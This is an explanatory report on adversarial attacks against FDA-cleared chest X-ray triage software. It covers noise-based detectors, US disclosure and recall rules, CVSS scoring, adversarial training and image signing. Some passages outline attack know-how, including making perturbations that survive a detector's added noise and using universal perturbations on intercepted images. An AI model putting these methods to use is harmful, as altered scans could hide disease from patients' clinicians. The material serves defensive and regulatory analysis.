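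The ensemble was even easier to fool. The team computed a one-step perturbation for each model separately, and the average of these perturbations fooled all the models at once.

The evidence is weaker for two of the defenses. Levy's team could not get the published ensemble or the RBF network to perform well on clean images, so they used standard networks of similar size instead. Most of the attacks also assumed full knowledge of the model and the defense. That is a lot to know about a commercial product, though Levy and colleagues argue that an attacker could buy one and extract the model. Even without access to the denoiser's parameters, they cut accuracy to 3% by training substitutes with the same design.

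### A detector that nobody can evade?

A more recent detector uses random noise. In Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026), in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, the idea is that a classifier's answer on a genuine image should barely move when someone adds a little noise, whereas an adversarial image depends on a delicate pattern that the noise may disrupt. The score then jumps back toward the correct answer. The detector adds noise eight times, takes the median change in the score, and raises an alarm if it exceeds

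θ = 2 · std(t)

where t is the change that the same noise causes on clean images.

The two researchers tested this on three network designs with children's chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and photographs of the retina. On average, the detector caught 94.8% of adversarial images and wrongly flagged 3.0% of clean ones. It did best on chest X-rays with a ResNet network, where it caught 99.1% and wrongly flagged 2.5%. It also outperformed a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance. The method needs no extra training, so a manufacturer could add it to an existing product fairly easily.

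The averages leave out failed attacks and images that the classifier misread before any attack. Leaving out failed attacks is reasonable, since they do no harm. When the researchers counted all 624 chest X-rays in one test, detection fell to 86.1%, with false alarms still at 3.0%. Detection rose to 98.0% when they kept only the X-rays that the classifier had originally read correctly and confidently, but that meant discarding 31% of the X-rays. A hospital can't discard borderline X-rays, and an attacker may well prefer to target them.

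With the average figures, the example device would generate about 300 false alarms a month beside the five true ones.

In the paper's conclusion, the researchers go much further and refer to "the inability to craft an adaptive attack," meaning one designed to evade the detector, but they do not report trying one. Elsewhere they write more carefully that how well their method resists adaptive attacks depends on how hard it is to make an attack that survives noise. They also concede that the method would work less well against visible patches.

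Making an attack survive noise doesn't look very difficult. In the reported experiments, the attack stopped as soon as the classifier's answer flipped, which tends to leave the image just inside the wrong category, where a small disturbance can send it back. A real attacker could simply keep going. They could also include the noise in the calculation and choose the perturbation δ that raises the average loss over eight noisy copies of the image:

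(1/8) · Σ J(θ, x + δ + ηᵢ, y)

θ is the model's parameters, as in the earlier attacks, and each ηᵢ is a different sample of random noise. If the wrong answer holds on all eight copies, the score hardly changes when the detector adds its own noise, so there is no alarm. A 20-step attack would need 160 gradient calculations instead of 20, which is still very few.

Levy and colleagues note that earlier researchers had already made perturbations that withstand this kind of interference, and the denoiser they defeated was also a defense built around noise. Nobody has shown that the same approach works on this detector, and the extra noise might force the attacker to make larger changes to the image. But no experiment supports the claim that adaptive attacks are impossible, and the record of similar defenses makes it unlikely.

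A detector like this is still somewhat useful against an attacker who uses a standard attack and doesn't know about the detector. Keeping it secret would help, but that is hard with a product sold to hundreds of hospitals. Levy and colleagues advise hospitals to focus instead on securing the network and digitally signing images.

### The ECRI contract

Until recently, nobody had the job of tracking how imaging AI performs across American hospitals. On December 3, ECRI (2026) announced that the FDA had awarded it a contract to monitor the real-world performance of AI devices.

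*FDA 授權 AI 醫材突破 1,600 款 攜手 ECRI 建立醫院監控系統追蹤實測成效* (康, 2026) summarizes the plan from a report in the trade magazine *Medical Device and Diagnostic Industry*. ECRI will set up a Clinical AI Advisory Group of hospitals from across the country, which will supply 12 months of data from actual use. ECRI will also test selected devices in its laboratory. The results will appear in performance dashboards on a public website, so that regulators, manufacturers and hospitals can spot problems early.

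The timetable is less clear. When Schabacker described the contract in November, he gave no dates, value or names of participating hospitals, according to Health Data Management. Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, reports that ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027. If the hospitals collect their 12 months of data after joining, the full set won't be ready until about spring 2028. Yesil describes the system as working in real time, which may eventually be true, but the project is still recruiting hospitals.

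The project could be very useful for detecting drift. 康 quotes Schabacker's reason for it: a device that did well in testing can perform quite differently with other patients and in other workflows. Twelve months of data from several hospitals should reveal such differences. The data might also reveal a universal perturbation used at many hospitals, but if the dashboards show only combined figures, averaging would hide a small attack on one hospital.

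### Registries and accreditation

The ACR has worked on the same problem for longer. ACR (2024) launched Assess-AI with a service that tracks whether a product's inputs, including imaging equipment and protocols, stay stable. This is good for finding a new scanner that causes the software to make errors. But an altered X-ray normally comes from the usual scanner and protocol, so those records would not distinguish it from an unaltered one.

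The college also recognizes radiology facilities that follow good practice through its ARCH-AI program. Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* reported that 22 health systems with 965 facilities had joined and more than 50 other systems were preparing to. AHRA's *ARCH-AI Assess-AI Helping Hospital Administrators Advance Responsible AI in Medical Imaging* explains that facilities qualify by attesting to their own arrangements for governance, security, testing and monitoring.

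Accreditation should be more demanding. On December 1, the ACR announced what it calls the world's first accreditation program for radiology facilities that use AI. Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026) says the program will start with ten pilot sites in early 2027 and assess areas including security, local acceptance testing and continuous performance monitoring. Facilities will also keep an inventory of the AI they use, which will help a hospital that learns of a flaw in a product check whether it has that product.

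The underlying ACR standard calls for facilities to watch for drift and safety problems, define "stop rules" for when they will stop using a product, and maintain strong access controls and logging. Logs could help an investigation because they might show who opened or changed an image. But the standard lists security and performance as separate tasks, and in many hospitals separate departments would handle them. A radiology team that sees a fall in sensitivity may never talk to the security team about a strange login on the PACS.

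### Whether hospitals can do the work

Hospitals vary greatly in how much of this work they can do. A large teaching hospital may employ data scientists and physicists who can maintain charts and investigate alarms, while a small rural one may have nobody who can. According to 24x7's *AHA Urges FDA Adopt Risk Based Oversight AI Enabled Medical Devices*, the American Hospital Association (AHA) told the FDA that existing device rules do not yet fully account for problems such as drift, and worried about anything that might limit AI adoption in rural hospitals and those serving poorer patients. In its letter, the AHA asked the FDA to align evaluation after sale with the existing clearance routes, because a separate framework could add redundant work.

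In the fall of 2025, the FDA asked for practical ways to detect, assess and mitigate changes in the performance of AI medical devices over time, as Law (2025) reports in *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring*. Some manufacturers saw little need for new rules. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* quotes one group's argument that the quality management rules already require manufacturers to monitor feedback, handle complaints and improve their products.

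That is correct as a description of the law, but complaints are a poor substitute for measurement, since most misses never lead to one.

Someone also has to be able to act on an alarm. Schabacker urged hospitals to settle in advance who has the authority to override a device, suspend it across a unit and decide that it is safe to use again. Suspending triage software should be an easy decision, since radiologists can go back to reading the queue without it. It would be harder in a department that had cut staff because of the software.

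### Checking for manipulation at little extra cost

The ECRI project and the ACR registry are mainly meant to find software that has stopped working well, and a fall in accuracy looks much the same whether a new scanner or an attacker causes it. A hospital that already compares the software's answers with its radiologists' reports could tell the two causes apart fairly cheaply.

The comparison produces a list of patients whose pneumothorax the software missed, about 20 in an ordinary month. The hospital could automatically rerun the software on the archived copy of each X-ray, as a manufacturer might when investigating a complaint, and investigate any that the software now flags. In the month with five altered X-rays, about 25 reruns would find all five, provided the archived copies are unaltered and the software reads them correctly. The reruns would take about four minutes in total at ten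 seconds each, the average time Qure.ai reported for its product.

Errors in the automatic reading of reports would matter much less for this test than for a control chart. If they added 88 false misses to the list, the hospital would need another 15 minutes of computing, and the software would again leave those X-rays unflagged. Even a single altered X-ray could stand out, because the test compares two answers about the same patient rather than relying on a monthly average.

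This check would fit into Assess-AI, where the ACR gives participating facilities a tool for investigating cases in which the software and the report disagree. Rerunning the software could be the first step in those investigations. Facilities would need to record the software version and settings for every exam, because otherwise an ordinary update could look like tampering.

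## Deliberate testing, disclosure and the decision to recall

Rerunning the software on archived X-rays can reveal an attack that has already happened. A researcher, a hospital or the manufacturer could find the weakness earlier, before any patient is harmed, by deliberately testing the classifier on stored images. They could do this at any time after the product goes on sale. US law determines what the manufacturer must then do about the result.

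### What the manufacturer owes after sale

The U.S. Code's *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*, better known as section 524B, gives the manufacturer of an internet-capable device three main duties:

- It must give the FDA a plan to "monitor, identify, and address" security vulnerabilities after sale, in a reasonable time. The plan has to include coordinated vulnerability disclosure, an agreed process by which a finder reports a flaw to the manufacturer before making it public.
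- It must keep the device secure and make patches available. Known unacceptable vulnerabilities can wait for a regular update cycle, but the manufacturer must patch critical ones that could cause "uncontrolled risks" as soon as possible.
- It must supply a software bill of materials, which lists the software components in the device.

In its February 2026 guidance, the FDA recommends that the plan name the people responsible, the sources they will watch and how often, and the time they need to develop and deliver a patch. The suggested sources include security researchers, the National Vulnerability Database and a catalog of exploited flaws kept by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

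Databases like these work well for shared components. If someone finds a flaw in a database program, every manufacturer can check its bill of materials for that program. But no other product contains the example device's trained parameters, so no entry will describe their weaknesses unless someone tests this classifier.

Periodic security testing is the more useful part of the plan, and the FDA suggests doing it annually or at another interval that suits the risk. Attacks improve between tests even when the model is locked. Pal and colleagues' diffusion attack, for example, appeared in 2026, two years after the FDA cleared SmartChest. A manufacturer that tested its classifier only once, before clearance, would know only how it performed against older attacks.

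### Older products

According to the FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, section 524B does not apply to submissions made before March 29, 2023. The law covers an older product only when its manufacturer makes a change that needs a new FDA review. The manufacturer of a locked classifier cleared in 2021 could keep selling it for years without having to submit a plan to the agency.

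This exception probably covers many products. The FDA's list had 691 AI devices in July 2023 and 1,614 in September 2026, so roughly four in ten may have been first submitted before the law applied. Some of their manufacturers will have filed again since then.

The FDA's general powers over device safety, which the 2022 law expressly preserved, still apply to older products. *Medical Device Cybersecurity* (2023), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, explains that the FDA can direct manufacturers to tell users about a vulnerability and to fix it. If they don't, the FDA may find that the device violates federal law. At the time, FDA officials had not identified a need for more authority. The Congressional Research Service reports that Congress has since required the FDA to assess whether it needs new powers to oversee how AI devices perform after deployment.

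Morgan Lewis' *From Vulnerability to Violation* (2025), a law firm's analysis, points out that the FDA's 2025 guidance did not explain how devices that nobody can patch any more could comply with section 524B.

A hospital can ask the manufacturer for the date of its latest FDA submission and a copy of its disclosure policy.

### How a report becomes an advisory

The flaws found in GE Healthcare's scanners show how disclosure usually works. In May 2020 the security company CyberMDX told GE Healthcare that many of its imaging machines, including CT, X-ray and mammography systems, relied on default passwords for remote maintenance. An intruder on the hospital network could use these passwords to access the machines. CISA published an advisory about seven months later, in December, which rated the flaws 9.8 out of 10 for severity and warned that an attacker might be able to manipulate patient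 data. Hospitals could not change the passwords themselves and had to ask GE Healthcare to do it.

The FDA sometimes adds its own alert to a CISA advisory. It did so on December 22, 2021, a day after CISA published an advisory on a Fresenius Kabi infusion system, according to the FDA's *Cybersecurity* page. The company had written new software, but about 1,200 pumps also needed new hardware.

Some people who find flaws publicize them before a fix is available. An independent research firm publicized flaws in St. Jude Medical's heart implants in 2016, and the FDA issued a safety communication in January 2017. Abbott, which had acquired St. Jude, released an update for its pacemakers that August and another for its other implants in April 2018. Patients and attackers therefore knew about the flaws for months before they could be fixed.

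A researcher who fooled the example device would face the same choice. The manufacturer should acknowledge the report, repeat the test on the researcher's images and assess the risk. The researcher could then publish the size of the change that fools the classifier, which helps hospitals and is of little use to an attacker. Publishing a universal perturbation would be much riskier, because anyone could download it and add it to an X-ray.

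An advisory also has to reach someone who can act on it. GAO interviewed 25 organizations representing hospitals, patients, manufacturers and others. They described problems that included not knowing whom to contact in the federal government and having trouble understanding its vulnerability notices. An advisory about adversarial images would probably be even harder to act on, because it would normally go to the hospital's security team, which may not know how radiologists use the flags.

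### Records about the model itself

The FDA page lists 18 cybersecurity alerts from June 2013 to January 2025. They cover insulin pumps, heart implants, patient monitors, gene sequencers and software components that many products share. None concerns a model's response to an altered image. The FDA knew of no injuries from these flaws and no device in clinical use that anyone had purposely targeted.

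The list is selective, though. It leaves out the GE Healthcare imaging advisory, so a missing entry proves little.

The closest precedents for disclosing such flaws come from outside medicine. In March 2020 the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which handles vulnerability reports, published a note warning that attackers can make classifiers trained by gradient descent give wrong answers. That note covered a whole class of models, but a weakness in a particular company's model can also get an official record. The public catalog of vulnerabilities has an entry for Proofpoint's email filter. Researchers had used the scores in its email headers to build a copy of its classifier, then used the copy to work out which messages would get through.

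Most recorded flaws in medical products are not adversarial. Mitra and colleagues cite a survey of more than 966 products that found 993 vulnerabilities in hardware, operating systems and applications. Attack code was publicly available for 160 of them. Mitra and colleagues also argue that current security assessments often overlook weaknesses in AI models.

The survey is still relevant to adversarial images, because an attacker usually needs an ordinary security flaw to gain access to the image. The GE Healthcare passwords could have provided that access. Fixing such flaws protects the classifier indirectly, even if nobody has considered adversarial images.

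### Why outsiders rarely test

Most researchers can't obtain a commercial classifier. Manufacturers sell to hospitals, usually keep the parameters secret and may run the software on their own servers. A researcher would need a hospital that has bought the product and is willing to let them attack a copy.

Triage software is also awkward to attack from outside because it returns only a flag. Attacks that rely on yes-or-no answers often need thousands of attempts per image. At ten seconds an attempt, 10,000 attempts would take about 28 hours. Training a substitute model and attacking that would be quicker, and Finlayson and colleagues' results suggest it might work well if the substitute resembles the product.

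The software license may be another obstacle. Many commercial licenses forbid reverse engineering, and some restrict publishing test results. A researcher who breaches the license could face a lawsuit, and the hospital could lose access to the product. Hospitals have the most bargaining power before they sign, so that is the time to ask for the right to run security tests and report the results to the manufacturer and the government.

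A hospital with this right could do a useful test without expertise in neural networks. If someone gave it a universal perturbation for chest X-rays, it could take 180 stored X-rays on which the example device correctly flagged a pneumothorax, add the pattern to each and count the flags that disappear. At ten seconds per image, the software would finish in half an hour. If many flags disappeared, the hospital would have proof that the device is vulnerable, but a good result would show only that this pattern fails on this product.

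Manufacturers could also make later investigations easier by adding features that preserve evidence of an attack, which the FDA asks them to consider in *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016). The example device could store a cryptographic hash of every image it receives, a short fingerprint that changes if any pixel changes. At 32 bytes each, the hashes for 10,000 exams a month would take up 320 kilobytes. An investigator could compare them with hashes computed from the archive to find any image that had changed on the way to the software. An image altered before it reached the archive would still match.

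### A severity score built for software bugs

Security teams need some way to decide which flaws to deal with first. As one option, the FDA suggests the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which produces a number from 0 to 10. In version 3.0, which the guidance cites, the basic score for a flaw confined to one system is the sum of two parts, rounded up to one decimal place:

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

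exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

C, I and A stand for the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. The other letters stand for where the attacker has to be, how complex the attack is, what privileges it requires and whether it needs a user to act. The system assigns a fixed number to each possible rating.

One attack on the example device requires the classifier's parameters. The attacker must be on the local network (0.62) and the attack is complex (0.44), but it needs no login on the device (0.85) and no action by a user (0.85). These values give an exploitability of 1.62. The attack seriously damages integrity (0.56) but does not affect confidentiality or availability, so the impact is 3.60. Together, the exploitability and impact give a score of 5.3.

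A universal perturbation differs only in being simple to use, which raises the complexity number to 0.77.

| Attack on the example device | Complexity | Damage to integrity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs the parameters | High | High | 5.3 |
| Universal perturbation | Low | High | 6.5 |
| Universal perturbation, rated by someone else | Low | Low | 4.3 |

All three scores count as "medium." The first attack requires a skilled person with a stolen model, while anyone on the network with a downloaded file can carry out the second, yet their scores differ by only 1.2 points. Even the ranking depends on judgment. As the last row shows, a rater who considers changing one flag minor damage would score the universal perturbation lower than the laboratory attack.

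The score also leaves out much of what matters here, such as how many patients the attack could affect and how long it could go unnoticed. The version 3.0 factors for the maturity of attack code can lower the basic score but not raise it, so publishing a working pattern would not raise the second score above 6.5.

The FDA warns manufacturers to consider the weighting of such scores carefully and has them assess patient harm separately. A medium score therefore doesn't establish on its own how much a flaw could harm patients. But a busy hospital that sorts hundreds of advisories by score may never reach this one.

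### Whether the weakness counts as a vulnerability

A manufacturer might reply that it has nothing to disclose, because all neural networks have this weakness to some degree, researchers have known about it for more than a decade, and the example device still meets its specification of 90% sensitivity.

The last point is a reasonable reason not to file an adverse-event report, but it fails here. The FDA defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness in a system that a threat could exploit. One of its examples is a class II device that still meets its specifications, with no reported malfunctions or injuries and no evidence of an attack. The manufacturer nevertheless concludes that the risk is unacceptable, because the vulnerability creates a new way for the device to fail and nothing in the design prevents it.

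The argument that everyone already knows about the weakness is harder to answer. Several FDA deadlines start when the manufacturer learns of a vulnerability. If knowing about the general weakness of neural networks counted, those deadlines would have passed before most of these products went on sale. Counting every new research paper would have manufacturers sending notices every week, and hospitals would stop reading them.

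A sensible middle course is the FDA's concept of a "cybersecurity signal", which is any information that points to a possible vulnerability that could affect a device. A paper showing that some chest X-ray classifiers are easy to fool would be a signal, so the manufacturer should check whether its own product is too. A successful attack on the product itself would demonstrate a vulnerability. A later discovery should count as new if it makes the attack materially easier or more harmful, for example if the attack no longer requires the model's parameters.

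This is an interpretation, and the FDA has not published its own. But the agency names "model evasion" as a threat in its draft guidance on AI, which makes it hard for a manufacturer to argue that adversarial images are not a security issue at all.

### Controlled and uncontrolled risk

Once the manufacturer accepts that its product has a vulnerability, the FDA recommends weighing how easily someone could exploit it and how badly a patient could be hurt. The agency offers a five-level scale of harm, which includes "negligible" (temporary discomfort), "serious" (an injury that needs professional treatment), "critical" (a permanent or life-threatening injury) and "catastrophic" (death).

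The manufacturer then has to decide whether the risk is controlled or uncontrolled. It is controlled if the remaining chance of patient harm is acceptably low, taking existing protections into account.

| | Controlled risk | Uncontrolled risk |
|---|---|---|
| Usual response | Routine update or patch | Fix as quickly as possible, with interim protection |
| Report of a correction to the FDA | Generally not required | Required, with a conditional exception |

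For an uncontrolled risk, the FDA does not intend to enforce the reporting requirement if the manufacturer meets four conditions:

- It knows of no deaths or serious adverse events linked to the vulnerability.
- Within 30 days of learning of the vulnerability, it tells its customers, identifies interim protections and makes a plan to fix the problem.
- Within 60 days, it distributes a tested fix that makes the risk acceptable. A protection outside the device, such as a change to the hospital network, can sometimes serve as the long-term fix.
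- It actively participates in an organization through which companies share information about security threats, and sends that organization its customer notices.

These conditions give manufacturers a good reason to act quickly and openly. The first, a lack of known injuries, is at least somewhat reassuring for a hacked insulin pump, but it is weak reassurance for adversarial images because so few misses lead to a report.

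The 2016 guidance is still current. It cites quality rules that the FDA has since replaced, but the agency has added a preface that directs manufacturers to the new ones. The FDA's 2026 guidance uses the same distinction between controlled and uncontrolled risk, and Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) describes it as a supplement to the 2016 guidance.

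The 30- and 60-day periods are recommendations. Section 524B legally requires manufacturers of the products it covers to patch, "as soon as possible," critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks, but it sets no number of days.

### Corrections, removals and recalls

Part 806 of the FDA's regulations covers manufacturers' repairs and withdrawals of products already in use. A "correction" includes a software update at the hospital, and a "removal" means taking the product away. The manufacturer must report either one to the FDA within ten working days of starting it if the purpose is to reduce a risk to health or to fix a legal violation that may present such a risk. It doesn't have to report the information again if it already did so in an adverse-event report. It must keep a record of why any unreported correction didn't have to be reported.

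A recall is a correction or removal of a product that violates the law. Manufacturers start almost all recalls themselves, and the FDA then assigns a class:

| Class | Likely effect on patients |
|---|---|
| I | A reasonable probability of serious harm or death |
| II | Temporary or reversible harm, or a remote probability of serious harm |
| III | Harm is unlikely |

Part 806's definition of a risk to health corresponds to recall classes I and II. A routine security update for a controlled risk normally counts as a device enhancement, which is neither a recall nor reportable.

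If a manufacturer doesn't fix a vulnerability that poses an uncontrolled risk, the FDA may consider the device reasonably likely to cause serious harm or death, which is the standard for a class I recall.

### A laboratory attack with full access

Suppose the example device's manufacturer gives a university team the classifier's parameters. The team runs a 20-step attack on 180 X-rays that the software had correctly flagged, and a change of 2 grey levels removes 170 of the flags. (These and the later test results are invented.)

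The potential harm is high, but an attacker would have to steal the model's parameters, intercept each X-ray on its way from the PACS to the software, and compute a new perturbation for it before the software reads it. This would be very difficult if the manufacturer keeps the parameters on its own servers and the connection is encrypted and authenticated.

In a similar example from the FDA, a device has an open communication port. An attacker would need physical access to use it, so the manufacturer judges the risk acceptable and closes the port in a routine update.

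The manufacturer of the example device could reasonably do the same by classifying the risk as controlled, advising hospitals to check their encryption settings and improving the classifier in a later version. A recall would be hard to justify. Most competing products would probably fail the same test, and hospitals that stopped using the software would lose its benefits to avoid an attack that hardly anyone could carry out.

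However, the manufacturer should first check whether the attack requires the parameters. The university team could spend a few days attacking a substitute model instead. If perturbations developed on the substitute removed, say, 100 of the 180 flags, secrecy would offer much less protection than the manufacturer had assumed.

The manufacturer should also check the connection, because some hospitals may not encrypt it. If the attack works without the parameters and many customers have unprotected connections, the manufacturer should treat the risk as uncontrolled and notify those customers.

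### A pattern that works on any X-ray

Suppose a researcher sends the manufacturer a universal perturbation that changes each pixel by no more than 4 grey levels. Adding it to a chest X-ray that the device would normally flag removes the flag 70% of the time. The attacker needs access to the image, but no model parameters or special skill.

If someone added the pattern to every X-ray at one hospital, the device would flag 54 pneumothoraces a month instead of 180. Total flags would fall from 1,160 to 348, or from about 39 a day to 12. Radiologists would probably notice within days. But an attacker who added it only to a particular patient's X-ray would have a 70% chance of removing the flag, and nobody would see a change in the totals.

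This risk is uncontrolled wherever the software accepts images over an unprotected connection. It closely resembles the FDA's example of the class II device that still meets its specifications, where the manufacturer tells customers within 30 days to disconnect the device from the hospital network and distributes a patch within 60 days.

Disconnecting the example device would mean switching it off, since its images arrive over the network. That could easily do more harm than the attack, because the device would still give early warning of 54 pneumothoraces a month even if someone altered every X-ray. The FDA advises against interim protections that add more risk than the vulnerability poses. But if radiologists have come to rely on the flags, their patients would be safer with no software than with software the radiologists wrongly trust.

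Most hospitals should therefore keep the software running and protect the connection. The manufacturer should tell them about the pattern within 30 days, explain how to turn on encryption and authentication, and ask them to read unflagged X-rays promptly. A hospital that can't protect the connection and relies heavily on the flags should suspend the software.

The manufacturer could also release a filter that looks for this particular pattern. The software would multiply each pixel's grey level, measured relative to its surroundings, by the pattern's value at that point and add up the results. If the pattern is present at full strength on a million pixels, it contributes

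4 × 4 × 1,000,000 = 16,000,000

If the X-ray's fine detail varies by about 10 grey levels and is unrelated to the pattern, it typically contributes only about 4 × 10 × 1,000 = 40,000. Real X-rays are less random than this, but the gap is so large that the filter should work well. A known pattern is easy to find for the same mathematical reason that tiny changes can fool a classifier.

The filter would only be a temporary fix, because an attacker could get around it by computing a different pattern. Still, it might be ready within 60 days, whereas retraining, testing and possibly getting a new clearance could take much longer. Encryption and signed images would also protect against other patterns, but hospitals would have to do some of the work themselves.

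Sending out the filter would be a correction to reduce a risk to health, so part 806 would require a report unless the manufacturer met the four conditions. If the FDA treated the correction as a recall, class II seems most likely, because a radiologist still reads every X-ray, which makes serious harm less probable but still possible. Evidence that someone was using the pattern on patients would be a strong argument for class I. If an attack may have contributed to a death or serious injury, the manufacturer would also have to file an adverse-event report and could no longer use the exception.

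The manufacturer should report the correction even if it qualifies for the exception. It can't be confident that nobody has been hurt, and a public record would warn its competitors, whose products might be vulnerable to the same pattern.

US agencies have warned many manufacturers at once before. In March 2022, CISA published an advisory about Axeda, a remote-access program used in many companies' medical devices, and the FDA alerted manufacturers and users the same day. An advisory about a universal perturbation could work similarly, but each manufacturer would have to test the pattern on its own classifier, because a bill of materials would not show whether the attack succeeds.

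## Repairing the model: change control and the assumption of a fixed device

A manufacturer that finds its classifier too easy to fool can retrain it on attacked images, a method called adversarial training. The manufacturer can also leave the classifier unchanged and use digital signatures, access control and integrity checks to keep altered images from reaching it. A retrained classifier usually needs a new clearance before it can be used, while most image protections do not.

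### Retraining on attacked images

In adversarial training, the training program attacks each image before learning from it. It looks for the parameters θ that minimize the average, over all training images, of the highest loss an attacker can cause:

max J(θ, x + δ, y), where |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

For each batch of X-rays, the program runs an attack such as projected gradient descent against the current classifier. It keeps the correct diagnosis as the label and adjusts the classifier's parameters so that it diagnoses the altered X-rays correctly. This changes which perturbations work, so the program has to compute new ones for the next batch.

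Training a model on adversarial images does make attacks harder. Goodfellow and colleagues used their single-step attack in training and cut one network's error rate under that attack from 89.4% to 17.9%, but the network read handwritten digits, a much easier task than reading X-rays. In 2017 Aleksander Madry and colleagues at MIT trained a larger network on small color photographs altered by an iterated attack. Its accuracy on unaltered photographs was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for a network with ordinary training, and a 20-step attack still reduced it to 45.8%. Pal and colleagues' retrained chest X-ray classifier did little better than chance against their diffusion attack.

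The extra computing is manageable. With a 20-step attack, each training image takes about 21 gradient calculations instead of one, so one pass through a training set the size of SmartChest's would take about 200,000. The loss of accuracy is a bigger problem. One likely reason is that a classifier trained to ignore faint patterns also misses some faint signs of disease, and the edge of a small pneumothorax can be very faint.

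### What two points of specificity cost

Suppose adversarial training lowers the example device's specificity from 90% to 88% and leaves its sensitivity at 90%.

| Flags in a month | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 180 | 180 |
| False | 980 | 1,176 |
| Share that are correct | 15.5% | 13.3% |

The hospital gets 196 more false alarms a month, or six to seven a day. Each one moves a healthy patient's X-ray up the queue, possibly ahead of a sick patient's, and gives radiologists another reason to ignore the flags.

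Whether retraining is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. If the retrained classifier resists half of all attacks and an attacker targets five pneumothoraces a month, retraining prevents 2.5 misses a month and adds 78 false alarms for each. That is a reasonable tradeoff, given that lowering the threshold to reach 95% sensitivity in the earlier example added 98 false alarms for each extra pneumothorax found. But if the attacker targets only one pneumothorax a year, retraining adds about 4,700 false alarms for each miss prevented. With no verified attack on diagnostic AI in clinical use, even one a year at a single hospital is probably too high an estimate.

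### Protecting the image's path

With digital signatures, the scanner computes a hash of the X-ray together with the patient and exam numbers, and signs it with a secret key. The triage software has a matching public key, which can check a signature but can't create one. The check fails if anyone has changed even one pixel by one grey level. Because the signature covers the exam number, an attacker can't swap in another patient's healthy X-ray.

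The check takes a fraction of a second. Manufacturers don't have to invent a format for the signatures, because the DICOM standard has long included an option for them.

Encryption protects an image only while it travels between two machines, so an intruder inside the PACS could alter the X-ray there and send it on over a secure connection. Access control makes this harder by limiting who can log in and which machines can send images to the software. It matters most for systems that hold everything in one place. Solaiman (2025) warns in *From Bench to Bedside* that centralized health data gives adversarial attackers a single point of entry. A signature from the scanner would reveal the alteration to the X-ray even if the intruder got past these controls.

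Most of the work is organizational. Every scanner needs a key, somebody has to replace keys that expire or leak, and some older scanners may be unable to sign images. Hospital systems also make legitimate changes to images, such as compressing a file or correcting a patient number, and these can break the signature. If 1% of the example device's exams failed the check without any tampering, that would be 100 X-rays a month, about two of them with a pneumothorax.

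The software should analyze those X-rays anyway and show a warning on the worklist. It must not quietly skip them, because an attacker could then hide a pneumothorax by damaging the signature, without needing a perturbation. Three or four warnings a day are manageable, although staff will start to ignore them if the hospital doesn't fix the innocent causes.

| Attack | Adversarial training | Signature from the scanner |
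|---|---|---|
| Faint perturbation added on the network | Succeeds less often | Detected |
| Disease removed from the stored image | No protection | Detected |
| Faint perturbation added by a dishonest clinic before signing | Succeeds less often | No protection |
| Visible patch placed in front of the scanner | Little protection unless training included patches | No protection |

The manufacturer can retrain the classifier by itself and send the new version to every hospital. Digitally signing images also requires the cooperation of the scanner maker, the PACS supplier and the hospital. Section 524B requires the manufacturer to keep the device "and related systems" secure, and the FDA counts connections to hospital networks among those systems, but the manufacturer can't make a hospital replace an old X-ray machine.

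For the example device, protecting the path is the better first step because it stops more of the likely attacks and doesn't reduce accuracy. Retraining makes more sense for software that receives images from people with a reason to cheat, such as the insurer's mole classifier, because those people control the image before anyone signs it.

### When a change needs a new clearance

A manufacturer needs a new 510(k) for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, even if it is an improvement, and for a major change in intended use. The manufacturer makes the initial decision about whether a change requires a new 510(k). If it decides that the change does not, it documents the change in its own records.

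Under the FDA's 2017 guidance on software changes, a change made solely to strengthen security, with no other effect on the device, probably doesn't need a new 510(k). For other changes, the manufacturer considers whether they create or alter a risk of significant harm and whether they could significantly change clinical performance.

Turning on encryption for an existing connection should easily qualify as a security patch. A signature check that only adds a warning probably does too, although the FDA's 2026 cybersecurity guidance lists changes to authentication and encryption among those that may require a submission. A filter that blocks suspicious X-rays is a less clear case, because it would sometimes withhold a correct flag. A retrained classifier almost certainly doesn't qualify, even if its purpose is security, because it can give a different answer on any X-ray.

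This makes retraining a poor emergency fix. The conditional exception for uncontrolled risks allows 60 days for the whole repair. The manufacturer has to retrain and test the classifier before it can file a 510(k), and the FDA then aims to decide within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the manufacturer's answers.

The rules also give manufacturers a reason not to update older products. A manufacturer that retrains a classifier that predates section 524B would take on the full set of security duties, which it would avoid by leaving the classifier unchanged.

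### Getting permission in advance

A manufacturer can avoid the wait with a predetermined change control plan. The FDA proposed the idea in 2019 and Congress authorized such plans in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service. The manufacturer submits the plan with its application to sell the device. If the FDA authorizes both, the manufacturer can later make the changes listed in the plan without filing again.

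The FDA explained what it expects in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) and issued the current edition under the same title in August 2025. As Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, summarize the current edition, a plan has three connected parts:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes, how often the manufacturer expects to make them, whether they happen automatically and whether every hospital gets the same version.
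- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the new version and deliver it to users.
- The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, both separately and in combination.

A manufacturer that can't resolve a new version's test failure should record the result and not release that version. If the manufacturer departs from the plan, the device would generally become "adulterated" and "misbranded" in the legal sense, and the FDA could seize it or seek a court order.

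One of the FDA's hypothetical devices, triage software that looks for misplaced feeding tubes on chest X-rays, is close to the example device. The software's plan lets the manufacturer retrain the model to raise sensitivity and add compatible X-ray machines. But the manufacturer needs a new submission when it uses the same images to train the model to also find pneumothorax, even though the new function is just as accurate.

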